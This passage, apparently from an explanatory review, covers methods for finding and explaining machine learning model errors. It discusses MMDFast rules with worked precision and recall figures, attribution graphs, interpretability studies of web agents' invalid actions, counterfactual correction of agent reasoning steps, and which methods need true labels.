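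Engineers at Facebook used MMD to diagnose problems in two models. In a model that linked bugs to code changes, they found that long crash reports from iPhones and iPads were a major source of errors, which they reduced by adding features. In a model that recommended which on-call staff should handle a problem, they traced noise in the rankings to an outdated feature.

MMD was slow because it considered every feature. *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) introduces MMDFast, a much faster version. MMDFast trains a second model to predict where the first will be wrong, keeps the three features most useful for that prediction, and builds short rules from small decision trees. It adds rules until they cover a chosen share of the errors, 60% by default.

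One task was to predict whether changes to Python code would conflict when programmers combined them. MMDFast's rule covered changes that met either of these conditions:

- Programmers had changed files in parallel, and there was more than one commit (a saved set of changes).
- There were more than 23 added lines.

Across 11 datasets, MMDFast did better than MMD on ten according to a score that balances precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the rules flag. The table gives the median results for three datasets:

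| Dataset | MMD precision | MMD recall | MMDFast precision | MMDFast recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python conflicts | 0.169 | 0.476 | 0.344 | 0.624 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.195 | 0.877 | 0.203 | 0.850 |
| Heart failure | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.577 | 0.652 |

Low precision means that most flagged predictions may be correct, but the rules can still be useful. Eberlein and colleagues put the accuracy of good models on the Python task at about 95%, which would mean about 500 errors in 10,000 predictions. At the precision and recall in the table, MMDFast would flag about 907 predictions and catch 312 of the errors. Checking 907 randomly chosen predictions would catch about 45.

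These rules describe where errors occur, not what causes them. Large changes to code might mislead the model, or they might be hard for any model to judge. A developer could investigate by training a different kind of model and checking whether it makes mistakes in the same places.

The phishing study suggests that a system could instead combine SHAP values from thousands of failures to find the features that contribute most. That list could mislead without a comparison group, because a feature that matters to every prediction would also rank highly among the failures. MMD avoids this problem by learning from both correct and wrong predictions.

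### Looking inside language models

An attribution graph shows how information moves through a model. Its nodes represent parts of the input and the model's internal components, and its edges show how much each contributes to the next. To explain a wrong answer, a researcher starts from that answer's score and follows the largest contributions backwards. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses such graphs, but even their expanded version leaves out the weakest connections, so an error with many small causes could be hard to see.

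*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) maps the concepts that appear in a language model as it processes a prompt. At each layer, the method translates the model's internal state at the answer position into words. It measures the link between two concepts by slightly corrupting the part of the prompt most responsible for the first and recording how the probability of the second changes. For example, if a model took "bank" to mean a financial institution in a sentence about a river, the map might show the layer at which "money" overtook "water".

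A graph or map is only a hypothesis about what caused the answer. Researchers can test it by changing a component and running the model again. If the component caused the error, changing it should correct the answer without damaging other answers.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that operate websites and sometimes try to use a button or field that does not exist. Attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, differed most between valid and invalid actions in layer 22, so the heads there seemed a likely cause of the errors. But across several configurations, interventions that corrected many errors also made many correct actions wrong. The paper concludes that the errors come from many connected components and that no method focused on a single component can explain them.

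The number of correct actions that an intervention spoils matters because most actions may already be correct. If an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 actions, an intervention that corrects 60% of the errors but spoils 20% of the correct actions would fix 60 actions and spoil 180.

Redundant information made the tests harder to interpret. Corrupting the list of actions in the prompt changed the agent's decision only if that list was the sole source of the value the agent used. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value and could recover it from its history. Occlusion has the same weakness when either of two cues is enough for the prediction.

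*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) tests the agent's written steps instead of its internal components. It replaces a false claim in one step with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps fixed, and lets the agent continue. If the final answer becomes correct, the false claim counts as a cause of the failure. If not, the system tries other steps until a correction fixes the answer or it runs out of attempts.

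Repeated attempts at correction can identify false causes, because an agent's answers often vary from run to run. If an agent would reach the right answer in 30% of uncorrected reruns, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Rerunning the agent from the same points without corrections would show how many successes to expect by chance. A correction may also give the agent information it never had, in which case success shows how to repair the answer but not necessarily why it was wrong.

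### Which methods need the true label?

Someone who doesn't yet know that a prediction is wrong usually doesn't know the true label either, and this rules out several of these methods:

| Kind of explanation | What it needs the true label for | What it can do without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive attribution | Choosing the class to compare | Compare the prediction with the runner-up |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finding a change that corrects the prediction | Find a change that gives some other label |
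| CCE | Calculating the explanation | Nothing, unless the user guesses a label |
| Loss attribution | Calculating the loss | Nothing |
| Training-data attribution | Measuring influence on the loss | Measure influence on the predicted class's score |
| Group rules | Learning the rules | Apply existing rules to new inputs |
| Attribution graphs | Comparing the wrong answer with the right one, and checking that an intervention corrects it | Trace the answer that the model gave |

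Group rules are the most useful of these for finding undetected errors. Once developers have learned the rules from labelled data, they can use them to flag risky new predictions without knowing the true labels. The other explanations that work without the label can help explain a prediction but do not by themselves show whether it is wrong.

For some models, the true label arrives soon enough to make this a minor problem. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, so it can monitor the loss almost immediately. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and may never learn of some frauds its detector missed.

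Ground-truth labels can also be wrong, as expert reviewers found for some of a vision model's apparent mistakes. If a developer gave CCE a wrong label for an image that the model had classified correctly, CCE would look for concepts that misled the model and report them as the explanation, even though the model had made no mistake.
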